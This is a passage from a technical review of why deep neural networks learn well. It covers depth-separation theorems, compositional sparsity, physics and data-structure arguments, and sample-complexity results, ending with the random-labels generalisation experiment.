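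The main objection to using such theorems to explain why deep learning works is that if trained networks have nowhere near the maximum number of regions, their success can't depend on having exponentially many. Depth may still be useful, though, because a function can have a compact deep representation without a huge number of regions. Few real tasks call for a function that rises and falls a million times along a line.

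A related objection concerns how to measure a network's size. In *Deep Neural Variation Spaces*, Nakhleh and Nowak (2026) use the weights rather than the number of units. For a ReLU network, they multiply the weights along each path from input to output, take the absolute value, and, roughly, sum over all paths. They prove that depth makes almost no difference to this sum for functions of one variable, because a sufficiently wide shallow network can represent the same function as a deep one with a sum at most twice as large. For the sawtooth with k = 20, the sum is at least 1.1 trillion at every depth.

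Each tent map has to stretch the interval to twice its length before folding it. If each map reached only half its height, its output would never go past the next map's fold at 1/2, so further layers would add no pieces. This helps explain why random weights rarely produce a sawtooth.

It is not obvious that the path-based measure is the right one to use. Weight decay, a common penalty in training, is based on the sum of the squared weights. For the 20-layer sawtooth that sum is only 782, excluding biases, but for any shallow network that computes the same function it is more than four trillion. The path-based measure is high because it multiplies the weights along each path, which a sum of squares does not do. Telgarsky had already noticed a version of this problem, warning that because the sawtooth has slopes of 2^k, an analysis of generalisation based on slopes can "inadvertently erase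 the benefits of depth".

### Products and other natural functions

One reply to these objections is that some ordinary functions also need far more units in a shallow network than in a deep one. Rolnick and Tegmark (2017) prove in *The Power of Deeper Networks for Expressing Natural Functions* that a network with one hidden layer needs exactly 2^n units to approximate the product of n variables as closely as one likes, while a deep network needs at most 4n. For 20 variables, that is 1,048,576 units against at most 80.

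The deep network multiplies two numbers at a time. For a smooth nonlinear function σ with a non-zero second derivative at 0, the combination

σ(u + v) + σ(−u − v) − σ(u − v) − σ(−u + v)

is nearly proportional to uv when u and v are small. Four units can therefore multiply two numbers to any accuracy, by shrinking the inputs and enlarging the result to compensate. A tree of 19 such multiplications handles 20 variables with 76 units.

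The proof for shallow networks differentiates x1x2...xn with respect to each subset of the variables, which leaves the product of the others. This gives 2^n products, which are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the rest. A shallow network with m units can produce at most m independent functions in this way, so it needs at least 2^n units.

Intermediate depths again give most of the saving. Rolnick and Tegmark's construction multiplies variables in groups, using 2^b units for a group of b variables. For 64 variables, one hidden layer needs 2^64 units, or about 1.8 × 10^19. Two hidden layers need 2,304 units, using groups of eight, and three need 336, using groups of four. Multiplying in pairs takes six layers and 252 units. They conjecture that their construction is close to the best possible. They also suggest that with around a thousand units per layer, the number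 of layers needed is about the base-ten logarithm of n, which is six for a million variables.

Most of this saving comes from composition, and a smaller part comes from reuse. In the paired version, each factor feeds all four units of its multiplication. If each unit had to compute its own copies of the factors, the network for 64 variables would need 149,796 units. That is about 600 times the 252 needed with reuse, but still a tiny fraction of the 2^64 needed by a shallow network. Reuse plays a larger part in raising one variable to a high power by repeated squaring, but the total saving is smaller. For x^1024, a shallow network needs 1,025 units and a deep one needs at most 70.

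The theorem behind the gap for products requires a smooth nonlinear function whose Taylor series has enough non-zero terms, which excludes ReLUs. A finite ReLU network, however deep, has a finite number of linear pieces, so it can't approximate a curved function to arbitrary accuracy.

Requiring arbitrary accuracy over a continuous range of inputs also matters a great deal. If every input is either 1 or −1, the product depends only on whether the number of −1s is even or odd. A shallow network can compute this function, called parity, with about as many units as inputs.

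In Krishnan and Mossel's theorem, the advantage of depth again depends on the accuracy required. They study a product of n factors in which each input bit selects one of two fixed numbers for its factor. A ReLU network of depth n + 1 and constant width can compute the product exactly. For suitable numbers, such as 1 and the square root of a different prime for each bit, a network of depth d and width w can compute it exactly only if w^d is at least of the order of 2^n. But a threshold circuit of constant depth and polynomial size can closely approximate the product by adding the logarithms of the factors and exponentiating the sum.

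Rolnick and Tegmark also trained networks of various depths and widths to multiply 20 numbers, each drawn at random from between 0 and 2. The networks succeeded at roughly the depths and widths the construction predicted, and ReLU networks gave similar results. This is evidence that depth can help when training on a simple function. However, the average product is 1 while the median is about 0.003, so the average error depends mainly on how well a network predicts a few large products.

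Other theorems about products use units that add and multiply exactly. Delalleau and Bengio study a tree of such units that alternates between multiplying and adding pairs of values. With 1,024 inputs, the tree has 1,023 units, while a shallow network of such units needs 2^31, one for each term of the expanded polynomial. The theorem applies only if the shallow network must compute the polynomial exactly, and it does not cover ordinary neural units.

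Nadav Cohen, Or Sharir and Amnon Shashua proved a more general result in 2015, also for circuits that add and multiply. As An and colleagues summarise it, almost all functions that a deep network of moderate size can compute require an exponentially large shallow network to compute or even approximate. The exceptions form a set of measure zero, so choosing the weights at random would produce one with probability zero.

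They write the coefficients of the function as a tensor, a table with one dimension for each part of the input. Each hidden unit of a shallow network contributes a table that is the outer product of one list of numbers per dimension. If the full table is rearranged as a matrix, a shallow network with m hidden units can give it a rank, or number of linearly independent rows, of at most m. A deep network that combines the input in 20 pairs, with two features for each part, can reach a rank of 2^20. Its rank is lower only if certain determinants are exactly zero, which almost never happens for random weights.

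For this kind of circuit, the theorem supports Bengio and LeCun's claim that *most* functions with a compact deep representation have no compact shallow one. But a table of high rank can lie very close to one of low rank, so a small shallow network may approximate the function with moderate accuracy. Trained weights also aren't random, so the functions that networks learn may be among the exceptions. Rolnick and Tegmark describe the later extension to convolutional neural networks as a weak generalisation.

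### One extra layer

Most of the theorems so far compare one hidden layer with many, or let the number of layers grow with the size of the problem. It is harder to show that a single extra layer makes an exponential difference.

Ronen Eldan and Ohad Shamir proved in 2016 that a network with one hidden layer can need far more units than a network with two to approximate the same function. Their function depends approximately only on the distance from the origin and oscillates as that distance grows. In the deeper network, the first hidden layer can approximate the square of each input, the squares add up to the squared distance, and the second layer can turn that into the required wave. Each unit in the shallow network varies in only one direction, so approximating a wave that spreads out in every direction, even to within some fixed error, takes a number of units that is exponential in the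 number of inputs. The theorem holds however large the shallow network's weights are, but, as Safran notes, it measures the error over a heavy-tailed distribution, which occasionally produces very large inputs.

Progress beyond two hidden layers was slow. In *Sharp Representation Theorems for ReLU Networks with Precise Dependence on Depth*, Bresler and Nagaraj (2020) defined a class of functions for each depth and proved that networks with fewer layers approximate that class at a strictly worse rate. Safran's paper in August 2026 was the first to prove an exponential gap between two fixed depths where the shallower network has at least two hidden layers.

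Safran proves that every extra layer can save an exponential number of units. For each k of at least 2, he constructs a function with values between 0 and 1 that a ReLU network with k hidden layers computes exactly with width at most a constant times d^4. A network with one layer fewer has an average squared error of at least 1/24 unless its width exceeds 2^d/(2d(k − 1)). Always answering 1/2 would give an error of 1/12, so a shallower network within that width can at best halve this error. For d = 100 and k = 3, it would need a width of about 3 × 10^27 to get below 1/24, while the deeper network needs at most a constant times 10^8 to compute the function exactly.

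The construction is similar to the sawtooth, but in many dimensions. It places 2^d tiny cubes near the corners of a larger cube and puts a copy of a hard function in each. It shifts the corners slightly so that no flat surface can cut through more than d of the tiny cubes. The deeper network's first hidden layer maps all the tiny cubes onto a single one, and its remaining layers compute the hard function there, so the same computation is reused for all 2^d cubes.

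A network with one layer fewer can't do this with few units. Each unit in its first layer switches on or off along one flat surface, so w units affect at most wd of the tiny cubes. In every other cube, the first layer is linear and can be merged into the next. The network is then effectively one layer shallower, but it must still compute the same hard function that was used to build the copies. Repeating the argument removes the layers one at a time.

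The drawback is that Safran's inputs lie at a distance from the origin that is exponential in d³, and shrinking them to an ordinary size would make the function exponentially steep. Gal Vardi and Ohad Shamir showed that an exponential separation from networks with three or more hidden layers, for functions and inputs without such extreme scales, would have major consequences for threshold circuits. Separating two hidden layers from three is the most promising case, because Safran knows of no such consequence there, but it was still open when he wrote.

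He does prove a version of that case for exact computation. The function is defined on an ordinary cube, and its slope is at most 2√d. A network with three hidden layers can compute it with width polynomial in d, but one with two hidden layers needs at least 2^(d−1)/d units in its first layer to match it exactly. A smaller two-hidden-layer network might still approximate it well.

*Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks* (2026) proves that constant-depth networks of polynomial width can't approximate certain "deep quadratic" functions. Networks whose depth grows with the logarithm of the problem size can represent these functions and learn them efficiently. The proof approximates the constant-depth networks with polynomials instead of counting oscillations.

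Exponential gaps also depend on where the inputs lie. Safran cites a theorem by Daniel Hsu and colleagues about inputs spread evenly over the cube from −1 to 1 in each dimension. Under this theorem, one hidden layer of polynomial width can approximate a function to any fixed average accuracy if the function's slope stays below a fixed limit as the dimension grows. On the unit ball, by contrast, Safran and colleagues found a function of limited slope for which a second hidden layer saves an exponential number of units, if the shallow network's weights are at most exponentially large.

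## Whether real tasks have the structure the argument needs

Depth separations concern functions that theorists chose because depth helps with them. Step 1 of the argument claims that tasks such as recognising a face or continuing a sentence are similar enough to these functions to benefit from depth too. Tomaso Poggio of MIT and his collaborators have developed this claim furthest. They define the structure a task needs, show how efficiently a deep network can approximate functions with that structure, and prove that a very large class of functions has it. Because the class is so large, their proof doesn't settle whether real tasks benefit from depth, so step 1 also depends on evidence about images, language and the physical world.

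### Compositional sparsity

A function is compositionally sparse if it is a composition of a moderate number of small functions, called constituent functions, each with only a few inputs. For a function of d variables, Poggio and Fraser (2024), in *Compositional Sparsity of Learnable Functions*, require that the number of constituent functions grow no faster than some fixed power of d and that each depend on at most a constant number of variables.

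Danhofer and colleagues illustrate the definition with a graph of five inputs in which no constituent function takes more than three. One function of this kind is:

u = g1(x1, x2)
v = g2(u, x3, x4)
w = g3(u, x5)
y = g4(v, w)

If each variable can take ten values, tables for the four constituent functions have 100, 1,000, 100 and 100 entries, or 1,300 in total. A single table for all five inputs would have 100,000 entries. The value u enters both g2 and g3, so this function involves reuse in the strict sense. The definition allows reuse but doesn't require it, so a tree of two-input functions also qualifies.

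Terms like "constant" and "fixed power" are only meaningful for a family of functions in which the number of inputs grows. Poggio and Fraser give the example of detecting a car in images of any size. As the images get larger, the limit on the number of inputs to each constituent function has to stay the same. For a single function of 20 variables, the definition excludes nothing, because the constant could be 20.

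The depth of the graph must also be able to grow. Poggio's *A Perspective* (2026) defines compositional sparsity using a graph of fixed depth, but such a graph can't represent a task that depends on all of a large input. With three inputs per function and ten levels, the output can depend on at most 3^10 = 59,049 inputs, fewer than the 62,500 pixels in a 250 by 250 image.

### The approximation theorem

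Mhaskar, Liao and Poggio (2016), in *Learning Functions*, proved that deep networks can approximate tree-shaped compositional functions with relatively few parameters, and later work extended the result to other graphs. In Danhofer and colleagues' version, a shallow network needs on the order of ε^(−d) parameters to approximate a function of d variables to within ε, while a deep network that matches the function's compositional graph needs on the order of d × ε^(−2). For 20 variables and an error of 0.1, ignoring constants, the shallow network needs 10^20 parameters and the deep network needs 2,000.

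The proof for the deep network applies the earlier bound for smooth functions, (1/ε)^(n/m), to each constituent function separately, so n is the number of inputs to that function. With ε = 0.1 and m = 1, each of the 19 two-input functions in a tree with 20 inputs needs about 100 parameters. A single function with ten inputs would need about 10^10, far more than the rest of the tree combined.

Errors in the lower functions also affect the higher ones. Poggio's 2025 paper shows that if each of L levels has slope at most K, the total error is at most L × K^(L−1) times the error of one level. For a tree with 20 inputs, which has five levels, keeping the total error to 0.1 when K = 1 means keeping each function's error to 0.02. This raises the number of parameters from 2,000 to 47,500. When K = 2, the tree needs about 12 million parameters. Both numbers are far smaller than 10^20. But in a graph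 with 100 levels and K = 2, errors could grow by a factor of more than 10^31, and the theorem would no longer guarantee anything useful.

Poggio and colleagues point out that the network only has to contain the graph, not match it exactly, though all of the network's parameters then have to be trained. An exact match is unusual, since nobody knows the graph for a task like recognising dogs, and practical networks are very large.

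Huang, Rosasco and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Sparse Compositional Functions with Norm-Constrained Neural Networks*, handle large networks by limiting the size of the weights instead of their number. They take roughly the square root of the sum of the squared weights in each layer, then multiply the results for all layers. Again ignoring constants, their bound guarantees an error of around 0.1 for a five-level tree of two-input functions when this product reaches 10^30, which averages about 27 per layer over the network's 21 layers of weights. Without the tree structure, the corresponding product for 20 variables is 10^131 over 13 layers, or about 12 billion per layer. The advantage of composition therefore doesn't depend on counting parameters.

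### What the shallow figure means

The figure of 10^20 for a shallow network is tight for arbitrary smooth functions of 20 variables, because no reasonable method does much better. Mhaskar and colleagues call a method "reasonable" if a small change in the function leads to only a small change in the chosen parameters. They also explain that the result guarantees only that *some* function in the class is this hard to approximate. That function might be "unreasonably pathological", and they could not rule this out for ordinary neural networks.

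For compositional functions, 10^20 is in general only an upper bound on the size a shallow network needs, and a much smaller one might be enough. Poggio and colleagues consider it natural to assume that shallow networks need exponentially many units here too, because these networks have no general way to exploit the composition. They acknowledge that this requires proof for particular functions. Proofs exist for the sawtooth and several other examples, but Poggio and colleagues say that no formal proof is available for one of their own examples, a polynomial raised to the power 1,024.

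For some compositional functions the figure is far too high. Suppose a function takes the average of 20 inputs between −1 and 1 and then applies any function of one variable with slope at most 1. This function is a tree of two-input functions, because one can add the inputs in pairs. But each unit in a shallow network can compute the average by itself, so about ten units are enough for an error of 0.1.

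Poggio and colleagues also present a new theorem as an example of the limits of shallow networks, but it doesn't prove that deep networks are more accurate. Its proof shows that the worst-case error of a shallow network with N units is at least about 2^(−N/(n−1)) for n inputs, while that of a deep network is at most a constant times N^(−4/n). For 20 inputs and 1,000 units, the shallow network's lower bound is about 10^−16 and the deep network's upper bound is 0.25 times the constant, so the shallow network could still be far more accurate.

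The theorem is therefore strong evidence that deep networks can represent compositional functions compactly, and much weaker evidence that shallow networks can't. The second claim depends on the separations in the previous section, each of which applies only to particular functions.

### Every efficiently computable function qualifies

In 2017, Poggio and colleagues wrote that it was "not clear" why practical problems should belong to this class. Poggio and Fraser later answered that every efficiently computable function is compositionally sparse. A function is efficiently computable if some program can compute it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. For functions of real numbers, they also require a bounded slope.

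Danhofer and colleagues call the statement a conjecture, but they prove it using Boolean circuits. The idea is easiest to see with a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer with a head that moves along a tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time. Suppose we write down the whole tape after every step, marking the head's position and internal state. Each cell then depends only on the same cell and its two neighbours one step earlier. The record is therefore a graph of small functions with three inputs each, and a program of 100 steps needs around 20,000 of them.

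Danhofer and colleagues use a standard construction that needs fewer gates. It turns a program of T steps into a circuit with on the order of T log T gates, so a million steps take roughly 20 million gates, ignoring constants. They replace any gate that has more than two inputs with a tree of two-input gates. Poggio's 2025 paper turns such a circuit into a neural network by replacing each gate with a small group of units, and handles real numbers by rounding them to a fixed number of bits.

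Unlike the theorem about trees, which needs no reuse, this construction relies on it almost entirely. Each cell of the tape affects three cells at the next step, so the same values enter many later computations. Expanding the graph for 100 steps into a tree, with a new copy of each value every time it is needed, would take more than 10^47 functions instead of 20,000.

The result answers the objection that compositional sparsity is rare. If any reasonably fast program can recognise dogs, some deep network of moderate size can too. However, the graph may have as many levels as the program has steps, so the theorem doesn't show that a network with a practical number of layers is enough.

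A more serious problem is that the class of compositionally sparse functions is very wide. It includes the functions that encryption programs compute, because those programs also run quickly, even though their designers want the output to look random to anyone without the key. Danhofer and colleagues cite a result that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can learn every function in the class from examples. Compositional sparsity therefore can't by itself explain why networks learn vision and language so well. Poggio and colleagues had already noted in 2017 that all computable functions are compositional in a broad sense and that only certain subclasses give deep networks an advantage.

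In *A Perspective*, Poggio argues that the theory applies fully to AI because every AI system runs on a digital computer. This is true of the functions that trained networks compute, but also of a network that has memorised random labels, so it isn't evidence about the tasks. He is more cautious about the brain, saying it is unknown whether all its functions are efficiently computable. He suggests that language and abstract reasoning may be easier to reproduce on a computer than emotions and bodily drives.

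He also makes a testable prediction about transformers, the networks behind most language models. Each transformer layer contains an ordinary feed-forward network, and removing most of that network's weights should reduce accuracy only slightly. The number of weights left in each row or column of a weight matrix should depend on how many inputs the constituent functions take, not on the layer's width. He cites emerging evidence that, in some cases, one can remove up to 99 per cent of a language model's weights without doing much damage.

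The theorem doesn't imply that the number remaining after pruning will stay constant as layers become wider, though that would be an interesting result. It guarantees that a sparse way to compute the function exists, but a trained network may compute the same function densely. Successful pruning could also just mean that the network was larger than it needed to be.

### Locality and symmetry in physics

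Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2016) offer a narrower explanation, based on physics, in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?* They argue that physics makes the functions people care about a tiny and unusually simple subset of all possible functions. A typical yes-or-no function of n yes-or-no variables takes 2^n bits to describe, which is more than the number of atoms in the universe once n exceeds 260. The functions that matter in physics are much simpler because the logarithm of a probability is often a low-degree polynomial, most interactions are local, and the same laws hold everywhere.

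A small image shows how much each of these properties helps. Suppose the log-probability of a grey image of 28 by 28 pixels is a polynomial of degree two in the pixel values. This polynomial has 308,505 coefficients. If only pixels that are next to each other horizontally or vertically interact, 3,081 remain. If the same coefficients also apply at every position, there are only five.

Real images are not this simple, but the example shows why locality and symmetry are such powerful assumptions. It doesn't involve depth. To explain why depth helps, Lin and colleagues argue that much data comes from a hierarchical process, in which each stage produces the next, and that a deep network can be more efficient than a shallow one on such data.

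The main difficulty is that we can't infer how complicated a category such as "dog" is from the fact that light and matter obey local laws. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) objects that the functions of real interest recognise objects such as dogs from pixels, and are not simply polynomials of low degree.

Poggio and colleagues make the related objection that calling an image compositional is misleading, because only a function of the image can be compositional. Deciding whether a photograph shows a dog and encrypting that photograph are both functions of the same image, but they have little in common. Poggio and colleagues also note that local rules can produce behaviour of any complexity. In the Game of Life, each cell on a grid lives or dies according to its immediate neighbours, but the game can carry out any computation. Their theorems don't cover the hierarchical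 processes that Lin and colleagues describe, because the stages of those processes need not consist of functions with few inputs.

Poggio and colleagues prefer an explanation based on the brain. A neuron can't connect to every part of an image, so the brain has to use local steps and reuse its components. Animals survived because such methods solved enough of the problems that mattered, and people may ask compositional questions because those are the ones their brains can handle. This plausibly explains why human labels suit deep networks. It works less well for protein structure prediction, another success of deep learning, because nature determines the right answers there. Poggio and colleagues call their view a conjecture and say that neither the physical nor the biological argument is rigorous.

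### Parts and wholes in images and language

More direct support comes from the data. Objects have parts, sentences contain words, and words contain syllables. Poggio and colleagues cite an analysis of natural images by Daniel Ruderman, who found similar statistics at different scales. They attribute this similarity to the parts of objects being objects themselves. Mhaskar and colleagues argue that processing images and text requires algorithms that work at any position and can extend to larger inputs, and that such algorithms are naturally compositional.

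For language, Poggio and Fraser give the example "The red apple fell from the". A model can predict the next word mainly from "apple", "fell" and "from". This suggests that each step needs only a few earlier words, but needing few words is not quite the sparsity in the definition. The important words would be in different places in another sentence, and finding them may require looking at the whole text. The function that chooses the words therefore has many inputs, even if the function that uses them has few. The choosing function may still break down into smaller steps, but the example doesn't show this.

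Poggio and colleagues also ran an experiment on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. They trained two five-layer networks in which each unit took input from a small patch of the layer below. One used the same weights at every position, as convolutional networks normally do, and the other had separate weights for each position. Both did significantly better than fully connected networks with two or five layers. This is good evidence that local connections suit the task and the benefit doesn't come only from sharing weights. But since both local networks had five layers, the experiment doesn't show how many levels of parts the task has.

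In his thesis, *The Physics of Data and Tasks*, Favero (2025) tested the idea of parts and wholes differently, by modelling data with random grammars. Their rules expand each large-scale element into smaller ones, much as a sentence expands into phrases and then words. He analysed how diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise step by step, would behave on such data. He predicted a phase transition, an abrupt change at a particular point in the process, and found one in experiments with both images and text.

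This is some of the better evidence for step 1, because the experiments could have contradicted the prediction. But other kinds of structure might produce a similar transition, and the result concerns the data rather than any particular question about them. The full argument also requires different tasks to have parts in common. Poggio and colleagues say explicitly that we have to assume several questions about natural images share their first steps.

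### Manifolds and multi-index models

Tasks might also be learnable for reasons that have little to do with parts. Danhofer and colleagues discuss two such accounts.

The manifold hypothesis is that real data occupy only a small, curved, low-dimensional surface within the space of possible inputs. For example, photographs of one rigid toy may have thousands of pixels, but if only the camera's two angles and the direction of the light change, three numbers describe every image. The task is then a composition f(x) = h(g(x)), where g finds those three numbers and h computes the answer from them. Approximating h with an error of 0.1 takes about 1,000 parameters, however many pixels the images have.

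This explains well why a task with many pixels need not be hard. Its weak point is the common assumption that g is smooth and easy to learn. This is true of artificial examples such as spheres and rolled-up sheets, but real data may be much less regular. Danhofer and colleagues note that theorems guarantee suitable mappings between curved surfaces and ordinary space, but that no practical algorithm reliably finds them for complex data.

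The surface must also have very few dimensions. If a scene contains ten objects that each vary in three ways, it has 30 dimensions, and a method that relies only on smoothness needs on the order of 10^30 parameters. Handling the objects separately takes ten functions of three variables, or about 10,000 parameters, plus those needed to combine the results. The two accounts are therefore compatible, and Danhofer and colleagues suggest that a full explanation may need both.

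The other account is the multi-index model, in which the output depends on only a few weighted sums of the inputs. The output is f(x) = g(Lx), where the matrix L turns d inputs into r sums and r is much smaller than d. If 1,000 inputs matter only through two sums, a learner has to find 2,000 weights and a function of two variables, which takes about 100 more parameters to approximate with an error of 0.1. One hidden layer is enough for this, so the model can explain how a network avoids the curse of dimensionality without being deep.

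It is attractive mainly because it describes training in detail. A network first searches for the relevant sums, making little visible progress, and then quickly fits the function g. However, Danhofer and colleagues point out that most of these results assume two-layer networks, or heavily restricted three-layer ones, and training methods that people rarely use. The number of examples needed can even depend on whether training uses each example once or several times.

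The model also works poorly for functions that combine many inputs nonlinearly. The product of 20 variables depends on all 20 separately, so r is 20 and the model offers no advantage, even though a tree of multiplications needs only 76 units. Object recognition is probably similar, because a wheel can appear anywhere in a picture and a few fixed sums of pixels would miss most positions.

The multi-index model is only partly an alternative to compositional sparsity. Huang and colleagues treat it as a special case, along with binary trees. A weighted sum of 1,000 inputs has too many inputs to be a single constituent function, but adding the terms in pairs turns it into a graph of two-input functions.

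## From fewer parts to fewer training examples

Step 3 of the argument is that a function with fewer parts to determine can be learned from fewer training examples. Statisticians have proved this for learners that choose from a restricted set of functions. Practical networks are large enough to fit almost any labelling of their training data, so these proofs don't apply to them directly, and researchers disagree about what should replace them.

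### Counting candidate functions

Suppose a learner has a finite list of candidate functions, one of which is always right, and picks any candidate that agrees with all the training examples. A candidate that is wrong on at least 1 per cent of inputs agrees with a random example at most 99 per cent of the time, so it agrees with n of them with probability at most 0.99^n. With N candidates, the chance that any such candidate agrees with all n examples is at most N × 0.99^n. If the list becomes ten times longer, about 229 more examples keep this bound the same.

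The earlier 20-input tree of 19 small tables has 1,900 entries, each of which can take ten values, so there are 10^1,900 ways to fill in the tables. About 436,000 random examples are enough to guarantee, with 99 per cent confidence, that any candidate that fits them all has an error rate below 1 per cent. A learner that allowed for any function of the 20 inputs would have to see nearly all of the 10^20 possible input combinations for the same guarantee.

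The learner may not know which inputs go together. There are about 8.2 × 10^21 ways to join 20 inputs in pairs, so not knowing the wiring multiplies the number of candidates by that amount, but it raises the number of training examples needed by only about 5,000. Nobody can check all 10^1,922 candidates one by one, but that problem belongs to step 4.

The number of examples needed in this calculation depends on how many entries the learner has to determine independently. With weight sharing, where the same table appears at all 19 places in the tree, there would be only 100 entries, and about 23,000 examples would be enough. Reuse in the strict sense also helps when the learner would otherwise learn several copies of the same intermediate result separately. But a learner that knew the copies were identical would need no extra examples for them, however many times it computed them.

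### How quickly the error falls

Most theorems about step 3 concern learning a function of real numbers from noisy examples. Each example is an input of d numbers and the function's value at that input plus random noise. The error is the average squared difference between the learned function and the true one. Charles Stone proved in 1982 that if we know only that the function is smooth, with roughly b bounded derivatives, the best possible error after n examples falls in proportion to n^(−2b/(2b+d)).

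We can see where this formula comes from by dividing the input space into cubes of side h and fitting a low-degree polynomial in each. Smoothness keeps the polynomial's squared error to about h^(2b). Each cube contains about n × h^d examples, and averaging over them reduces the squared error from noise to about 1/(n × h^d). Smaller cubes reduce the first error but increase the second. The two are equal when h = n^(−1/(2b+d)), which gives Stone's rate.

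Bauer and Kohler (2019), in *On Deep Learning as a Remedy for the Curse of Dimensionality*, replace d in this formula with a much smaller number, t. They consider functions built in levels. At the lowest level, a smooth function takes t weighted sums of the inputs. Each higher level adds up smooth functions of t results from the level below. They had in mind technical systems whose modules each depend on only a few quantities. They prove that a suitable neural network achieves an error of about n^(−2b/(2b+t)), apart from a logarithmic factor.

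Schmidt-Hieber (2017), in *Nonparametric regression using deep neural networks with ReLU activation function*, proves a similar result for ReLU networks whose depth grows with the logarithm of n. He also shows that, under mild conditions, no method can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors across all functions of this type.

Learning requires far less data when the error rate depends on t rather than d. For b = 2, t = 2 and d = 100, the error falls as n^(−2/3) if the learner can exploit the composition and as n^(−1/26) if it relies on smoothness alone. Reducing the error to a tenth then takes about 32 times as much data in the first case and 10^26 times as much in the second. These are squared errors, so a tenfold reduction makes the typical miss only about three times smaller. Making the typical miss ten times smaller takes 1,000 times as much data in the first case and 10^52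 times as much in the second.

The hardest constituent function determines how fast the error of the whole composition falls as data is added. If even one function takes ten variables, reducing the error tenfold requires about 3,200 times as much data instead of 32 times, however simple the others are. Less smooth functions also require more data. With t = 2 and b = 1, the factor is 100 instead of 32.

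The exponent doesn't depend on the number of constituent functions or on how many times later functions use each result. A tree with no reuse can therefore have the same rate as a graph with a lot of reuse. Reuse can only affect the constant in front of the rate, and neither theorem gives a useful value for that constant. The constants may be large, which Schmidt-Hieber suggests is a reason why deep learning outperforms other methods only on large data sets.

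He also compares networks with wavelets, a standard way to build functions from fixed local pieces. His test case is a function of the sum x1 + ... + xd. With 100 inputs and b = 1, a tenfold reduction in error takes networks about 32 times as much data, while wavelet methods need at least 10^51 times as much. The wavelet methods do badly because they fail to exploit the function's simple structure. The example doesn't show that depth helps, because one hidden layer is enough for such a function.

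### A small simulation

Bauer and Kohler also tested their method on artificial data. Their network had sparse connections arranged in levels, and the program chose the number of levels and the inputs per function by checking results on a fifth of the data. They compared it with ordinary fully connected networks and two standard methods based on the distance between inputs. The table gives the median error with 200 examples and little noise, as a percentage of the error from always guessing the average.

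| Method | Compositional function A (7 inputs) | Compositional function B (7 inputs) | Compositional function C (10 inputs) | Sum of one-variable functions (7 inputs) | Exponential of the distance from the origin (7 inputs) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sparse network in levels | 3.8 | 10.5 | 3.4 | 0.9 | 6.4 |
| Fully connected, 1 hidden layer | 10.6 | 36.4 | 23.9 | 0.5 | 6.5 |
| Fully connected, 3 hidden layers | 6.1 | 10.0 | 42.8 | 0.8 | 10.9 |
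| Fully connected, 6 hidden layers | 12.1 | 14.7 | 54.7 | 0.9 | 7.2 |
| Radial basis functions | 14.2 | 92.3 | 66.6 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| Nearest neighbours | 54.0 | 83.0 | 79.4 | 20.3 | 24.7 |

The sparse network did best by far on function C, with about a seventh of the error of the next-best method. Among the fully connected networks, the error rose from 24 to 55 per cent as the number of hidden layers increased from one to six, even though the function is compositional. The deeper networks were also narrower, so this isn't a clean test of depth, but it suggests that the sparse network did well because of its sparse connections rather than depth alone. Radial basis functions were easily the most accurate on the last function, which is smooth and depends on all seven inputs at once.

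The samples were too small to test the predicted rate. For function A, the sparse network's error fell faster than 1/n between 100 and 560 examples, which is faster than the theory allows in the long run.

### What large networks do to the proofs

Both theorems describe the network that best fits the training data within a restricted class. Bauer and Kohler fix in advance which units connect to which. Schmidt-Hieber instead limits how many parameters can be nonzero. For b = 2 and t = 2, that limit is roughly n^(1/3) × log n, or about 1,400 for a million examples, ignoring constants. AlexNet, the image network that made deep learning popular in 2012, had 60 million parameters and 1.2 million training images, and its training did not force most of those parameters to zero.

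It also isn't clear that gradient descent would find the best-fitting network in such a class. Schmidt-Hieber handles this with a separate term, the gap between the training error the network reaches and the lowest possible in the class. If the gap is large, the error on new inputs is about as large. He leaves open how large the gap is for gradient descent.

In May 2026, Huang and colleagues proved a similar result for networks of any width, using their limit on the norm, or overall size, of the weights. The exponent again depends on the dimension of the whole input only through the number of levels, but the guaranteed rate is much slower. For a tree of two-input functions with b = 2 and L levels, the exponent is 1/(4L + 2). A tree with 100 inputs has seven levels, so a tenfold reduction in error takes up to 10^30 times as much data. This is worse than the 10^26 that Stone's rate gives without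 any compositional structure. With 1,000 inputs, the tree structure reduces the figure from 10^251 to 10^42.

These are upper limits, and Huang and colleagues say they don't know whether their rates are the best possible. The real requirement is probably far lower. Still, for networks of realistic size, theory currently supports the direction of step 3 much better than any particular saving in training examples. The new theorem still covers only the best-fitting network within the norm limit, and gradient descent may find a different one.

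### Random labels

The main objection to step 3 comes from an experiment by Zhang, Samy Bengio (Yoshua's brother) and colleagues in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016). They replaced the label on each of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training photographs with a random choice from the ten categories, then trained standard networks on these labels without changing any settings. The photographs no longer contained any information about the labels, so a network could only reproduce the labels by memorising them.

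| Network | Parameters (millions) | Random labels: training accuracy (%) | Random labels: test accuracy (%) | True labels: test accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1.65 | 100.0 | 9.8 | 85.8 |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 1.39 | 99.8 | 9.9 | 76.1 |
| Fully connected, 3 hidden layers | 1.74 | 100.0 | 10.5 | 52.4 |
| Fully connected, 1 hidden layer | 1.21 | 99.3 | 10.6 | 50.5 |

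All four networks memorised the random labels almost perfectly but did no better than chance on the test photographs. Memorising took only a few times longer than learning the true labels. The networks also memorised labels for images of pure noise. On ImageNet, with about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 categories, a larger Inception network reproduced 95.2 per cent of the random labels. Trained on the true labels with the same settings, it got 59.8 per cent of the test photographs right.

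The table rules out any explanation based only on the network's design, because the same network, trained the same way, generalised well in one case and not at all in the other. Counting the candidate functions can't explain the good case either, because some of them fit the training data and fail everywhere else.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that a network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can produce any outputs on n different inputs, each consisting of d numbers. For all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images, training and test, that is about 122,000 weights. A fairly small shallow network could therefore match every training label and still give any answers on the test images.

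The explanation still failed when training penalised large weights. Weight decay stopped AlexNet from fitting random labels, but Inception and the fully connected networks still fitted them perfectly. With true labels, removing weight decay and all other aids to generalisation reduced Inception's test accuracy only from 89.1 to 85.8 per cent.

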